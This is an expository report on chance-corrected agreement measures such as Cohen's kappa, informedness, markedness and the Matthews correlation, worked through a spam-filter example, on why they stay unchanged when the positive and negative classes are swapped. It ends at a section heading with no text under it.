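# Chance-corrected agreement measures and their invariance when positive and negative classes are interchanged

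## What do recall, precision and accuracy measure, and what does guessing score?

A binary classifier sorts cases into two classes, conventionally called positive and negative. For example, a spam filter sorts messages and a blood test sorts patients. Two people who independently label the same cases, such as two doctors reading the same X-rays, produce data of the same form, so the same statistics can measure how well the two sets of labels match. The simplest of these statistics are proportions, such as the share of cases on which the two sets agree, but someone can score well on these proportions by guessing without looking at the cases.

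Chance-corrected agreement measures adjust for the score expected from guessing. Typically, they subtract that score from the raw score and rescale the remainder. The best known is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960 for comparing human raters. Others are informedness and markedness, which correct recall and precision in the same way, and the Matthews correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two-class labels. Swapping the names "positive" and "negative" throughout leaves all four unchanged, but it generally changes recall, precision and the F-measure.

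### Four counts and two margins

Suppose 100 messages arrive, 20 of them spam, and a filter flags 30 as spam. Of those 30, only 15 really are spam. That is enough to fill in a whole table:

| | Truly positive (spam) | Truly negative (ordinary) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive (flagged) | TP = 15 | FP = 15 | 30 |
| Predicted negative (not flagged) | FN = 5 | TN = 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | N = 100 |

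Statisticians call this a contingency table, and machine-learning researchers call it a confusion matrix. TP counts the true positives (spam that the filter flagged), FP the false positives (ordinary messages that it flagged), FN the false negatives (spam that it let through) and TN the true negatives. The row and column totals are called the margins, and dividing them by N gives two important proportions. Prevalence, p, is the share of cases that are truly positive, here 0.20. Bias, b, is the share that the classifier labels positive, here 0.30. Bias in this sense is not a fault, since every classifier has some value of b.

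David Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, distinguishes prevalence, a property of the population that the experimenter can't control, from bias, which whoever builds the classifier can choose by moving a threshold to flag more or fewer cases.

If the margins are known, any one of the four counts determines the other three. If 20 of 100 messages are spam and a filter flags 30, then TP = 15 means that the filter missed 5 spam messages, wrongly flagged 15 ordinary ones and correctly passed the remaining 65. A table of proportions therefore has only three free numbers, such as p, b and TP/N.

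### The raw scores

Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier labels positive, TP/(TP + FN) = 15/20 = 0.75. Specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it labels negative, TN/(TN + FP) = 65/80 = 0.8125. Both have a column total as denominator. Precision is the share of positive labels that are correct, TP/(TP + FP) = 15/30 = 0.50, and has a row total as denominator. Negative predictive value is the share of negative labels that are correct, TN/(TN + FN) = 65/70 = 0.929.

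Accuracy is the share of all labels that are correct, (TP + TN)/N = 80/100 = 0.80. It is also the average of recall and specificity weighted by class size, 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.8125, so the filter's performance on ordinary mail has four fifths of the weight. Averaging precision and negative predictive value with weights b and 1 − b also gives 0.80.

F1, the usual version of the F-measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts it is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 30/50 = 0.60, which equals the 15 true positives divided by the average of the 20 real positives and the 30 predicted ones. The measure comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces its popularity to an early textbook by C. J. van Rijsbergen and to the competitions that later adopted it.

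Recall, precision and F1 do not use TN. If the filter in the example correctly lets through 900 more ordinary messages, TN rises from 65 to 965 and accuracy rises to 0.98, but recall, precision and F1 do not change. This is arguably the right behaviour for a search engine, since users don't care how many irrelevant pages were left out of the results, and Powers grants that the F-measure is "not unreasonable" for a user interested in only one class. Ignoring TN is harder to defend when both classes matter.

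### What a guesser scores

A negative predictive value of 0.929 is less impressive than it sounds, because 80 of the 100 messages are ordinary and a message picked at random would be ordinary 80% of the time. Each of the other scores needs a similar comparison before it means much.

A guesser who flags 30 of the 100 messages at random has a 30% chance of flagging each spam message, and so catches 20 × 0.30 = 6 of them on average. The margins are the same as the filter's, so the other expected counts are 24 false positives, 14 false negatives and 56 true negatives. The expected proportion of true positives is p × b = 0.06, and the expected proportion of true negatives is (1 − p)(1 − b) = 0.56.

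Recall is 6/20 = 0.30, which equals b because anyone who blindly flags 30% of everything flags about 30% of the spam. Precision is 6/30 = 0.20, which equals p because a blind sample contains spam at the same rate as the pile it came from. Accuracy is (6 + 56)/100 = 0.62, and F1 is 12/50 = 0.24. These expected values are the chance levels of the scores.

| Score | The filter | Chance level | 30 blind flags | Flag everything | Flag nothing |
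|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | b | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.8125 | 1 − b | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.50 | p | 0.20 | 0.20 | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | 0.929 | 1 − p | 0.80 | undefined | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | pb + (1 − p)(1 − b) | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.60 | 2pb/(p + b) | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0 |

Scoring the expected table gives the expected score for each of the six measures above, because each is a linear function of TP when both margins are fixed. *The Dutch Draw* (Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues, 2022) shows this linearity in its analysis of a guesser who labels a fixed number of cases positive at random. The average of a ratio is not in general the ratio of the averages, so this does not hold for some other measures, such as TP/(TP + FP + FN), whose denominator still varies with TP. Fixing both margins is the usual way to model chance,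 but not the only one.

The chance level of 6 is an average, so a blind guesser will sometimes catch 4 spam messages and sometimes 9. The standard deviation here is about 1.8, so the filter's 15 is nearly five standard deviations above chance, and luck is very unlikely to explain it.

### Raising a score while knowing nothing

A blind guesser can raise several scores, including recall and F1, by increasing b. Recall reaches 1.00 if it flags everything, and F1 rises steadily to a maximum of 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.33 here. Precision stays at 0.20 for any b, but it depends on how much of the pile is spam. In a pile with 90% spam, blind flags would have a precision of 0.90.

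A guesser gets the highest accuracy by always choosing the larger class. Here, flagging a message blindly is right with probability 0.20 and leaving it alone is right with probability 0.80, so the guesser should flag nothing. That gives an accuracy of 0.80, so having no filter scores the same as the filter that catches three quarters of the spam.

In a classic example from 1884, Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States. *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research collaboration CAWCR, lists 28 tornadoes that he forecast, 23 that he missed, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, which gives an accuracy of 96.6%. A critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. That would have been useless, though, because it would have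 missed every tornado. Finley correctly forecast 28, while the same number of tornado forecasts issued at random would have hit about 2.

Van de Bijl and colleagues generalize the critic's approach. For each score, they find the value of b at which blind guessing does best and call the result the Dutch Draw baseline. On a bank-marketing dataset where about 12% of cases are positive, predicting negative for every case gives an accuracy of 0.883. On the Cleveland heart-disease data, where 139 of 303 patients are ill, predicting that everyone is ill gives an F1 of 0.629. When they trained five standard algorithms on the Cleveland data, two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method, scored below the baseline on the F-measure. The test set had only about thirty patients, a tenth of the total, so these two results prove little about the algorithms. *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline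 for Binary Classification* (2023) proves that, for any score that does not depend on the order of the cases, no classifier that ignores its input can beat the Dutch Draw baseline on average over the possible orderings.

Builders who tune a classifier to a score can unintentionally push it toward ignoring its input. The standard example is the English word "water". *The Present Use of Statistics in the Evaluation of NLP Parsers* (Entwisle and Powers, 1998) examined a well-regarded grammar parser whose dictionary listed "water" only as a noun, so it parsed "I water the plants" as a sentence with no verb. Entwisle and Powers argued that leaving out the verb would improve the parser's published statistics on almost any ordinary collection of text, because "water" is a noun in perhaps 99% of its appearances.

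Powers later gave the example in rounder figures. Suppose "water" is a noun 90% of the time and a tagger, a program that labels words with their part of speech, always answers "noun". With noun as the positive class, recall is 100%, precision and accuracy are both 90%, and F1 is about 95%. These are exactly the chance levels for p = 0.90 and b = 1. Reweighting precision against recall does not help, because any average of 90% and 100% lies between them. The tagger's failure shows only in its specificity, which is zero.

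Powers reports that guessing was a common way of tuning language systems towards a higher F-score, and that a better system could end up with a lower score. This is one researcher's account of his own field, and he gives no count, but the arithmetic shows why guessing would be tempting. The problem persists. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on choosing AI systems to act as judges, warns that safety test sets are often heavily lopsided, so a classifier can get high accuracy by always predicting the majority class.

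### Subtracting chance

Cohen's remedy, as Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, recounts it, was to subtract the chance level from accuracy and then stretch the result so that perfect agreement still scores 1. The recipe works for any score:

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (best score − chance level)

After chance correction, a guesser gets 0 on average, whatever the margins, and a classifier that reaches the best score gets 1. For the spam filter, with accuracy as the raw score and 1 as the best, this gives (0.80 − 0.62)/(1 − 0.62) = 0.47, which is Cohen's kappa. The guesser who flags nothing also has an accuracy of 0.80, but its chance level is 0.80 too, so its kappa is 0 and it no longer ties with the filter.

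Correcting for chance can make agreement look weaker. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared human verdicts with those of 21 language models, each judging other models' answers. On MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Chance can't explain all of that drop. The best judge had a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511, which would imply a chance level of about 0.69, but two evenly balanced labels give only 0.50. The raw agreement figures leave out items that the human raters called ties, which probably accounts for much of the difference. RewardBench, another of the paper's three benchmarks, allows a cleaner comparison because it has two possible answers in random order. There the same judge's score fell only from a raw agreement of 0.956 to a kappa of 0.898.

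*Balanced Accuracy* argues that correcting for chance is unnecessary when the truth is known, as it is for a classifier with a trusted answer key, because the goal is then accuracy against the truth and not consistency between raters. Kappa did originate as a measure of agreement between raters, but a blind guesser can match a trusted answer key by chance just as easily as it can match a fallible second rater. The paper prefers the plain average of recall and specificity, which is b/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 0.5 for any blind guesser that predicts positive with probability b. This score therefore already has a fixed chance level, at 0.5 instead of 0.

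Once the chance level is settled, the recipe's numerator raises little dispute, but its denominator can be defined in more than one way. *Understanding partition comparison indices based on counting object pairs* (2019) gives the textbook form, in which the best score is 1 regardless of the margins. Lippitt, Bedrick and Carlson (2026), in *Adjusted Similarity Measures and a Violation of Expectations*, point out that one may equally use the highest score that the observed margins allow. For 30 flags and 20 spam messages, that is an accuracy of 0.90, which raises the filter's corrected score from 0.47 to 0.64.

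## What happens to a table of results when positive and negative are interchanged?

The filter in the example catches spam, but its owner could just as well describe it as a detector of ordinary mail. The messages, decisions and mistakes would be the same, and only the meaning of "positive" would change. People usually choose by habit. Doctors call the disease positive, and search engineers call the relevant page positive. Some scores change a great deal with that choice, and others don't change at all.

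A score is a function f(TP, FP, FN, TN) that turns the four counts into one number, and a transformation is a rule that turns one table into another. A score is invariant under a transformation if the new table always has the same score as the old one. F1 is not invariant when positive and negative are interchanged, because its value changes for most tables, although it stays the same when TP and TN are equal.

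### Renaming the classes

Class exchange interchanges positive and negative for both the truth and the predictions. Suppose "positive" now means ordinary mail. A spam message that the filter caught used to be a true positive and is now a true negative, since the filter correctly recognised that it wasn't ordinary mail. An ordinary message that the filter wrongly flagged used to be a false positive and is now a false negative. So TP swaps with TN, and FP swaps with FN:

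| | Truly positive (ordinary) | Truly negative (spam) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive (not flagged) | TP = 65 | FP = 5 | 70 |
| Predicted negative (flagged) | FN = 15 | TN = 15 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | N = 100 |

Prevalence goes from 0.20 to 0.80 and bias from 0.30 to 0.70. The filter still gets the same 80 messages right and the same 20 wrong, but most of the raw scores change. The Jaccard index in the table below is TP/(TP + FP + FN) and is closely related to F1.

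| Score | Spam is positive | Ordinary mail is positive | The new value is the old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.8125 | specificity |
| Specificity | 0.8125 | 0.75 | recall |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.929 | negative predictive value |
| Negative predictive value | 0.929 | 0.50 | precision |
| F1 | 0.60 | 0.867 | 2TN/(2TN + FP + FN) |
| Jaccard index | 0.429 | 0.765 | TN/(TN + FP + FN) |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | accuracy |

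The same filter, tested on the same mail, can look mediocre with an F1 of 0.60 or good with an F1 of 0.867, depending on which class is called positive. Statisticians call these two numbers the proportions of specific agreement for the positive and negative classes, and they report them together. Powers notes that machine learning researchers adopted only the positive one.

The choice of positive class can also change which of two filters has the higher F1. Suppose a second filter catches 18 of the 20 spam messages but raises 20 false alarms. With spam as the positive class, its F1 is 0.62, higher than the original filter's 0.60. With ordinary mail as the positive class, its F1 is 0.845, lower than the original's 0.867.

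Accuracy stays at 0.80 because it uses TP and TN only as a sum. *Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) gives a short proof that P4, the harmonic mean of precision, recall, specificity and negative predictive value, is also invariant. Class exchange swaps precision with negative predictive value and recall with specificity, and the order of the terms does not affect a harmonic mean. For the filter, P4 is 0.709 either way. Informedness (0.5625), markedness (0.429), the Matthews correlation (0.491) and kappa (0.474) also keep their values, because each divides the share of hits beyond chance by another quantity, and class exchange changes neither.

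### Reversing one set of labels, or exchanging truth and prediction

Powers calls a task the inverse problem when positive and negative are interchanged in both the truth and the predictions. He calls a system perverse when they are interchanged in only one of the two. In what he calls the dual problem, truth and prediction change places.

A perverse spam filter is one that somebody has wired up backwards, so that it flags the 70 messages it should have passed and passes the 30 it should have flagged. It now catches 5 of the 20 spam messages and flags 65 of the 80 ordinary ones:

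| | Truly positive (spam) | Truly negative (ordinary) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted positive (flagged) | TP = 5 | FP = 65 | 70 |
| Predicted negative (not flagged) | FN = 15 | TN = 15 | 30 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | N = 100 |

Recall falls to 0.25 and specificity to 0.1875, so informedness is 0.25 + 0.1875 − 1 = −0.5625, the negative of its original value. Its magnitude is unchanged because the backwards filter still carries all the information of the original, and reversing every answer recovers it.

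Powers shows the relation on a plot of recall against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity). Blind guessers fall, on average, on the rising diagonal, and a classifier's informedness is its vertical distance from that line. The original filter is at (0.1875, 0.75), above the diagonal, and the backwards one is at (0.8125, 0.25), equally far below it. Exchanging the classes moves the original filter to (0.25, 0.8125), a different point at the same height above the diagonal.

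Reversing the predictions changes the size of kappa as well as its sign, from 0.474 to −0.290. Accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.20 and the chance level from 0.62 to 0.38. The numerator therefore goes from 0.18 to −0.18, while the denominator goes from 1 − 0.62 = 0.38 to 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The two kappas are equal and opposite only when the chance level is 0.50. The mismatch is clearest for a filter that never makes a mistake. If 20% of the mail is spam, reversing that filter's predictions changes its informedness from 1 to −1 but its kappa from 1 to only −0.47.

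A reversed sign is useful when "positive" means the same thing in the answer key and in the predictions. It is a nuisance in clustering, where an algorithm numbers its groups arbitrarily, so its group 1 need not correspond to group 1 in the reference grouping. *Normalised clustering accuracy* (2022) therefore requires a score to stay the same under any reordering of the rows alone or of the columns alone, and drops plain accuracy, the only index it considers that fails this requirement. With two clusters, accuracy could be 0.80 or 0.20 for the same grouping, depending on the numbering.

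The dual problem needs a different story. Suppose two doctors read the same 100 X-rays, and the first table in this report records Dr A's opinion in its columns and Dr B's in its rows. Neither opinion is the truth, so someone else might put Dr B in the columns:

| | Dr B positive | Dr B negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr A positive | TP = 15 | FP = 5 | 20 |
| Dr A negative | FN = 15 | TN = 65 | 80 |
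| Total | 30 | 70 | N = 100 |

When only FP and FN change places, prevalence swaps with bias, recall with precision, and informedness with markedness, while accuracy, F1, the Matthews correlation and kappa keep their values. For two doctors, this is a good reason to prefer a score that does not depend on whose ratings go in the rows. That reason does not apply to a spam filter with a trusted answer key, because the share of spam it caught and the share of its catches that were spam measure different things. Powers argues that both directions are worth measuring even between two raters or two events, and gives the example of cloud and rain, since cloudy days aren't always wet and rain occasionally falls from a clear sky.

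Combining these relabellings produces exactly eight tables, including the original. For example, exchanging truth with prediction, reversing the predictions and exchanging back has the same effect as reversing the truth labels, and reversing both sets of labels is class exchange. The eight tables correspond to the eight symmetries of a square with the four counts at its corners. Class exchange is a half turn, reversing one set of labels is a reflection from top to bottom or from left to right, and the dual problem is a reflection in the diagonal that runs from TP to TN. The four counts can be arranged in 24 ways, but the other 16 put TP and TN in the same row or column, which no relabelling of this kind can do.

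| Relabelling | TP, FP, FN, TN | Informedness | Markedness | Matthews correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 5, 65 | 0.5625 | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.474 |
| Class exchange (inverse) | 65, 5, 15, 15 | 0.5625 | 0.429 | 0.491 | 0.474 |
| Predictions reversed (perverse) | 5, 65, 15, 15 | −0.5625 | −0.429 | −0.491 | −0.290 |
| Truth reversed (perverse) | 15, 15, 65, 5 | −0.5625 | −0.429 | −0.491 | −0.290 |
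| Truth and prediction exchanged (dual) | 15, 5, 15, 65 | 0.429 | 0.5625 | 0.491 | 0.474 |
| Dual, then class exchange | 65, 15, 5, 15 | 0.429 | 0.5625 | 0.491 | 0.474 |
| Dual, then predictions reversed | 15, 65, 15, 5 | −0.429 | −0.5625 | −0.491 | −0.290 |
| Dual, then truth reversed | 5, 15, 65, 15 | −0.429 | −0.5625 | −0.491 | −0.290 |

The Matthews correlation has the simplest pattern, with one size throughout and a sign that records whether the labels are the right way round.

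### The same property under other names

Several groups of researchers have defined class exchange independently. Marina Sokolova and Guy Lapalme listed a set of invariances in *A systematic analysis of performance measures for classification tasks* (2009). Their invariance I1, as given in *LxCIM* (Brogueira and Figueiredo, 2025), requires a score to stay the same when TP swaps with TN and FP with FN, which is class exchange. *BenchMetrics* (Canbek, Taskaya Temizel and Sagiroglu, 2021) describes the others. A score satisfies I2, I3, I4 or I5 if changing only TN, TP, FN or FP, respectively, does not affect it. The remaining three concern multiplying the whole table, its columns or its rows by constants. F1 satisfies I2 because it ignores TN, but it fails I1.

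Canbek and colleagues test thirteen scores. They want a score to change when only the true labels or only the predictions are reversed, and to stay the same under class exchange. They name only two scores that fail. Normalised mutual information, which measures how much one set of labels reveals about the other, does not change when one set is reversed, so it gives a good filter and a reversed one the same score. F1 changes under class exchange. The list is incomplete, because recall, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are also among the thirteen, and class exchange changes all four, as the spam table shows.

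Data miners came to the same property through shopping baskets. They look for rules such as "customers who buy bread also buy butter", and a table for this rule counts the baskets with both, with only one and with neither. Bread plays the part of the prediction and butter the part of the truth. Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, set out properties for comparing the many scores in use, and Potin, Figueiredo and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern-Based Graph Classification*, restate four of them as follows:

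| Property | Requirement | In the terms used here |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Same score if bread and butter change places | Invariance under the dual problem |
| T2 | Opposite score if "no bread" replaces "bread", or "no butter" replaces "butter" | Reversed sign for a perverse system |
| T3 | Same score if both replacements happen at once | Class-exchange invariance |
| T4 | Same score if more baskets with neither arrive | No dependence on TN |

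If a score ignores TN (T4) and exchanging the classes never changes it (T3), then it must also ignore TP, so it can depend only on FP and FN. F1 and the Jaccard index satisfy T4 but depend on TP, so they cannot satisfy T3.

Any score with T2 in both its forms also has T3, because two changes of sign cancel out, but a score can have T3 without T2. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures* (2013) gives the odds ratio, (TP × TN)/(FP × FN), as an example, and Potin and colleagues give accuracy. Both scores can be rescaled to have T2. Reversing the filter's predictions changes its odds ratio from 13 to 1/13, so the logarithm reverses sign. Accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.20, so twice the accuracy minus 1 goes from 0.60 to −0.60. No change of scale can give kappa T2, because its value for the reversed predictions depends on the chance level as well as on the original kappa. Rescaling cannot remove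 class-exchange invariance, since any function of an invariant score is also invariant.

Luque, Carrasco and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Symmetry of Binary Classification Performance Metrics*, searched for symmetries by computer. They rescaled ten scores to run from −1 to 1 and applied many transformations to recall, specificity and class imbalance. Some of these do not correspond to any relabelling, such as replacing recall by 1 minus recall while holding specificity fixed. They found only three symmetries: exchanging the classes, reversing the predictions together with the sign of the score, and doing both. Their transformations did not include the dual problem, so the search could not have found the symmetry that F1 has.

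The terms for these reversals are easy to misread. Canbek and colleagues use "class swap" for reversing the truth labels alone, and Potin and colleagues use "class symmetry" for invariance under that reversal. Potin and colleagues also prove that a class-symmetric score cannot always rise with the number of hits when the margins stay fixed. Suppose there are 50 positive and 50 negative cases, and one classifier has 40 hits and 10 false alarms while another has 10 hits and 40 false alarms. Both flag 50 cases, so the margins are the same and the first classifier should score higher. But reversing the truth labels turns each table into the other, so a class-symmetric score must give them the same value. Full class exchange, which reverses the predicted labels as well, creates no such conflict because it leaves both tables unchanged.

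### Relabelling only some of the cases

Class exchange renames the classes for every case at once. Brogueira and Figueiredo define a stronger property, invariance to local exchange of classes, under which renaming the classes for any subset of the cases leaves the score unchanged.

Interchanging positive and negative for individual cases is natural when each case is a choice between two options. Suppose a model predicts the winners of football matches, and "positive" means that the first-listed team wins. Listing a match in the other order changes its true label and its predicted label, and nothing else. The order is arbitrary for each match, so there is no single choice of positive class for the whole dataset. Some datasets list every winner first, which leaves no negative cases and makes specificity, and therefore informedness, undefined.

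Relabelling one case turns a true positive into a true negative or a false positive into a false negative, or the reverse. A correct answer stays correct and a wrong one stays wrong. In symbols, the property is

f(TP, FP, FN, TN) = f(TP + δ₁, FP − δ₂, FN + δ₂, TN − δ₁)

for every δ₁ and δ₂. Full class exchange is the special case δ₁ = TN − TP and δ₂ = FP − FN, which for the filter means δ₁ = 50 and δ₂ = 10. So any score with the local property also has class-exchange invariance, but the converse fails badly. If ten of the filter's true negatives become true positives, the counts are 25, 15, 5 and 55. Informedness rises from 0.5625 to 0.619, markedness from 0.429 to 0.542, the Matthews correlation from 0.491 to 0.579 and kappa from 0.474 to 0.565. Accuracy is still 0.80.

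A score has the local property if and only if it is a function of accuracy. If a score depends only on the number of correct answers, TP + TN, and the number of wrong ones, FP + FN, then δ₁ and δ₂ cancel and the score cannot change. Conversely, suppose a score has the local property. For any table, choosing δ₁ = TN and δ₂ = FP gives the table (TP + TN, 0, FP + FN, 0), which must have the same score. The new table depends only on the numbers of correct and wrong answers, so the score does too. With N fixed, accuracy determines both numbers. Brogueira and Figueiredo prove the result slightly differently, by moving every table to the one in which the two kinds of correct answer are equally common, as are the two kinds of error. They add that every such score carries the same information as accuracy. This is a little too strong, because a score that records only whether accuracy is above 0.90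 also has the property and carries less information.

Local invariance is a serious drawback for spam. Choosing δ₁ = −15 and δ₂ = 15 turns the filter's table into 0, 0, 20 and 80, which is the table for flagging nothing, so any locally invariant score must rate the filter and no filter equally. Where the labels really are arbitrary, the lack of local invariance is the problem. A model that picks 80 winners out of 100 could, with identical predictions, have a kappa as low as −0.11 if the order in which the names are listed gives the counts 80, 10, 10 and 0, or as high as 0.62 if it gives 40, 0, 20 and 40. The AI judges that Norman and colleagues tested on pairs of answers face a task of the same form.

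Brogueira and Figueiredo also recommend this invariance when a model cannot favour one class. Their example is flash memory. In a standard model of it, a stored 0 turns into a 1 exactly as often as a 1 turns into a 0. If that model is right, any imbalance between the two kinds of error in a test is noise, and so is any change in a score that results from it.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Brogueira and Figueiredo tested sixteen methods for deciding which of two quantities causes the other, such as altitude and temperature, on a standard collection of 108 pairs. They compared AUROC, the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, with their own locally invariant score, LxCIM, which gives more weight to correct answers made with confidence. The two scores never differed by more than 1.9 percentage points for the same method,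 but this was enough to change the order of some methods. CDCI scored higher than CDS on AUROC (61.1 to 58.6) but lower on LxCIM (59.4 to 60.2). With so few pairs, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance.

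## Why do informedness, markedness and kappa stay the same?

Unlike F1, the spam filter's informedness, markedness, Matthews correlation and kappa stayed the same when ordinary mail became the positive class. All four scores are fractions with the same numerator, the filter's excess of true positives over chance, which does not depend on which class is positive. Their denominators differ, but each is a formula in prevalence and bias that gives the same value when the classes are swapped.

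### The excess over chance

From here on, lower-case letters are shares of all cases, so the filter has tp = 0.15, fp = 0.15, fn = 0.05 and tn = 0.65. A guesser with the same margins has a true-positive share of p × b = 0.06 on average. The excess, D, is the difference:

D = tp − pb = 0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09

Only true positives appear in this definition, so D seems to belong to the positive class. Writing out the margins, p = tp + fn and b = tp + fp, shows otherwise:

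D = tp − (tp + fn)(tp + fp) = tp(1 − tp − fp − fn) − fp·fn = tp·tn − fp·fn

The last step holds because the four shares add up to 1. The result is the determinant of the table. Swapping the positive and negative classes only reorders the factors in each product. For the filter, 0.15 × 0.65 − 0.15 × 0.05 becomes 0.65 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.15, and both equal 0.09.

Counting messages leads to the same conclusion. Compared with the guesser's expected table, the filter has nine more cases in each correct cell (15 against 6, and 65 against 56) and nine fewer in each wrong cell. The differences must all be the same size because, when the margins are fixed, one cell determines the other three. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, credit this observation to G. K. Gilbert, who made it in 1884 about Finley's tornado forecasts.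 Finley's 28 hits were about 26 more than expected by chance, and his correct forecasts of no tornado also exceeded chance by about 26.

D is hard to interpret by itself because its largest possible value depends on the class proportions. A perfect classifier has tp = p = b, so D is p − p², or p(1 − p). That is 0.16 when a fifth of the mail is spam and 0.25 when half is.

### Four denominators

Since tp = pb + D, recall is tp/p = b + D/p, which is its chance level plus D/p. In the same way, specificity is (1 − b) + D/(1 − p). Adding the two and subtracting 1 gives informedness:

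informedness = D/p + D/(1 − p) = D/[p(1 − p)]

The filter's recall is 0.45 above chance and its specificity is 0.1125 above chance. These amounts add up to its informedness, 0.5625, or 0.09/0.16. Interchanging the classes swaps the two amounts, so their sum stays the same.

Informedness also equals (recall − b)/(1 − p), where b is the chance level of recall. Ebert and Milne give a reason for dividing by 1 − p rather than 1 − b. A perfect filter would flag 20 messages, not 30, so its own chance level for recall would be 0.20, and it would beat that level by 0.80. The same reasoning works with accuracy. The filter gets 18 more messages right than a guesser who flags 30, and a perfect filter gets 32 more right than a guesser who flags 20 and averages 68 right. The ratio 18/32 is again 0.5625. Informedness is therefore the filter's gain over guessing divided by a perfect filter's gain.

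Markedness follows the same steps with rows in place of columns. Precision is tp/b = p + D/b and negative predictive value is (1 − p) + D/(1 − b), so

markedness = D/b + D/(1 − b) = D/[b(1 − b)]

This is 0.09/0.21 = 0.429 for the filter, and it also equals (precision − p)/(1 − b).

Kappa starts from accuracy. Both correct cells are D above chance, so accuracy is 2D above chance. The other half of kappa, 1 minus the chance level, is the share of cases that the guesser gets wrong, which is b(1 − p) + p(1 − b). Dividing top and bottom by 2 gives

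kappa = D / {[p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)]/2} = 0.09/0.19 = 0.474

Because fp and fn are each D below their chance levels, the denominator is also D + mean(fp, fn), here 0.09 + 0.10. Kappa is therefore the share of the guesser's errors that the filter avoids. The guesser makes 38 errors and the filter makes 20, so kappa is 18/38, or 0.474.

Ebert and Milne do not object to that reading, but they do object to treating kappa as a share of the best possible performance. Its formula takes a perfect score of 1 as the best and corrects that score for chance using the margins of the actual table, even though flagging 30 messages when only 20 are spam rules out a perfect score. They call this "incoherent" except when the two kinds of error are equally common.

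The Matthews correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Let the truth be 1 for spam and 0 for ordinary mail, and let the label be 1 for flagged and 0 for passed. The product of the two is 1 only for a true positive, so its average is tp. The averages of the truth and the label are p and b, so the covariance is tp − pb, which is D. A variable that is 1 with frequency p and otherwise 0 has variance p(1 − p). Therefore

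Matthews correlation = D/√[p(1 − p)b(1 − b)] = 0.09/√(0.16 × 0.21) = 0.491

### The rule for denominators

All four scores have the form D/n(p, b), where n is the normaliser. Exchanging the classes turns p into 1 − p and b into 1 − b but leaves D unchanged, so the score becomes D/n(1 − p, 1 − b). A score of this form is therefore invariant under class exchange exactly when n(p, b) = n(1 − p, 1 − b) for all p and b.

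Equal normalisers give equal scores, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose the score never changes under class exchange, and pick any p and b strictly between 0 and 1. Some table with these margins has a non-zero excess D. We can get one by taking the guesser's expected table, subtracting the same small share of cases from both wrong cells and adding it to both correct ones. Invariance requires D/n(p, b) = D/n(1 − p, 1 − b) for this table, and cancelling D leaves n(p, b) = n(1 − p, 1 − b). D must be non-zero because a table at chance level scores 0 whatever the normaliser is.

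| Score | Normaliser | After class exchange | Filter, spam positive | Filter, ordinary mail positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informedness | p(1 − p) | (1 − p)p | 0.09/0.16 = 0.5625 | 0.09/0.16 = 0.5625 |
| Markedness | b(1 − b) | (1 − b)b | 0.09/0.21 = 0.429 | 0.09/0.21 = 0.429 |
| Kappa | [p(1 − b) + b(1 − p)]/2 | [(1 − p)b + (1 − b)p]/2 | 0.09/0.19 = 0.474 | 0.09/0.19 = 0.474 |
| Matthews correlation | √[p(1 − p)b(1 − b)] | √[(1 − p)p(1 − b)b] | 0.09/0.183 = 0.491 | 0.09/0.183 = 0.491 |

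In each row, exchanging the classes only changes the order of factors or terms. A constant normaliser is also unaffected. For example, weighted relative accuracy, a score from rule-learning research, is 4D in Powers's form, so the filter scores 0.36 whichever class is called positive. Normalising by p alone gives recall minus its chance level, which does change with the choice of positive class: it is 0.45 for spam and 0.1125 for ordinary mail.

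The test also helps catch mistakes in formulas. In one passage of *Evaluation*, Powers gives the denominator of kappa as 1 − pb − (p + b)/2. For the filter, this is 0.69 when spam is positive and −0.31 when ordinary mail is positive, so it cannot be right. The correct expression is (p + b)/2 − pb, which is 0.19 in both cases and agrees with the kappa values in his worked examples.

Similar algebra explains the scores of the eight relabelled tables in the previous section. Reversing the predictions turns D into −D and b into 1 − b. This leaves the normalisers of informedness, markedness and the Matthews correlation unchanged, so these scores only change sign. Kappa's normaliser does change, so kappa changes in size as well as sign. Exchanging truth and prediction swaps p with b, which turns the normaliser of informedness into that of markedness.

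Some tables have a normaliser of zero. For example, a filter that flags nothing has b = 0 and D = 0, so its markedness and Matthews correlation are both 0/0. Powers sets the scores to zero in such cases and describes this as a limit, but for markedness it is a convention, because no limit exists. A filter that flags a single message has a markedness of 0.81 if that message is spam and −0.20 if it is not. Its informedness is 0.05 in the first case and −0.01 in the second, which is more sensible for a filter that has done almost nothing.

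### How far apart the four scores can be

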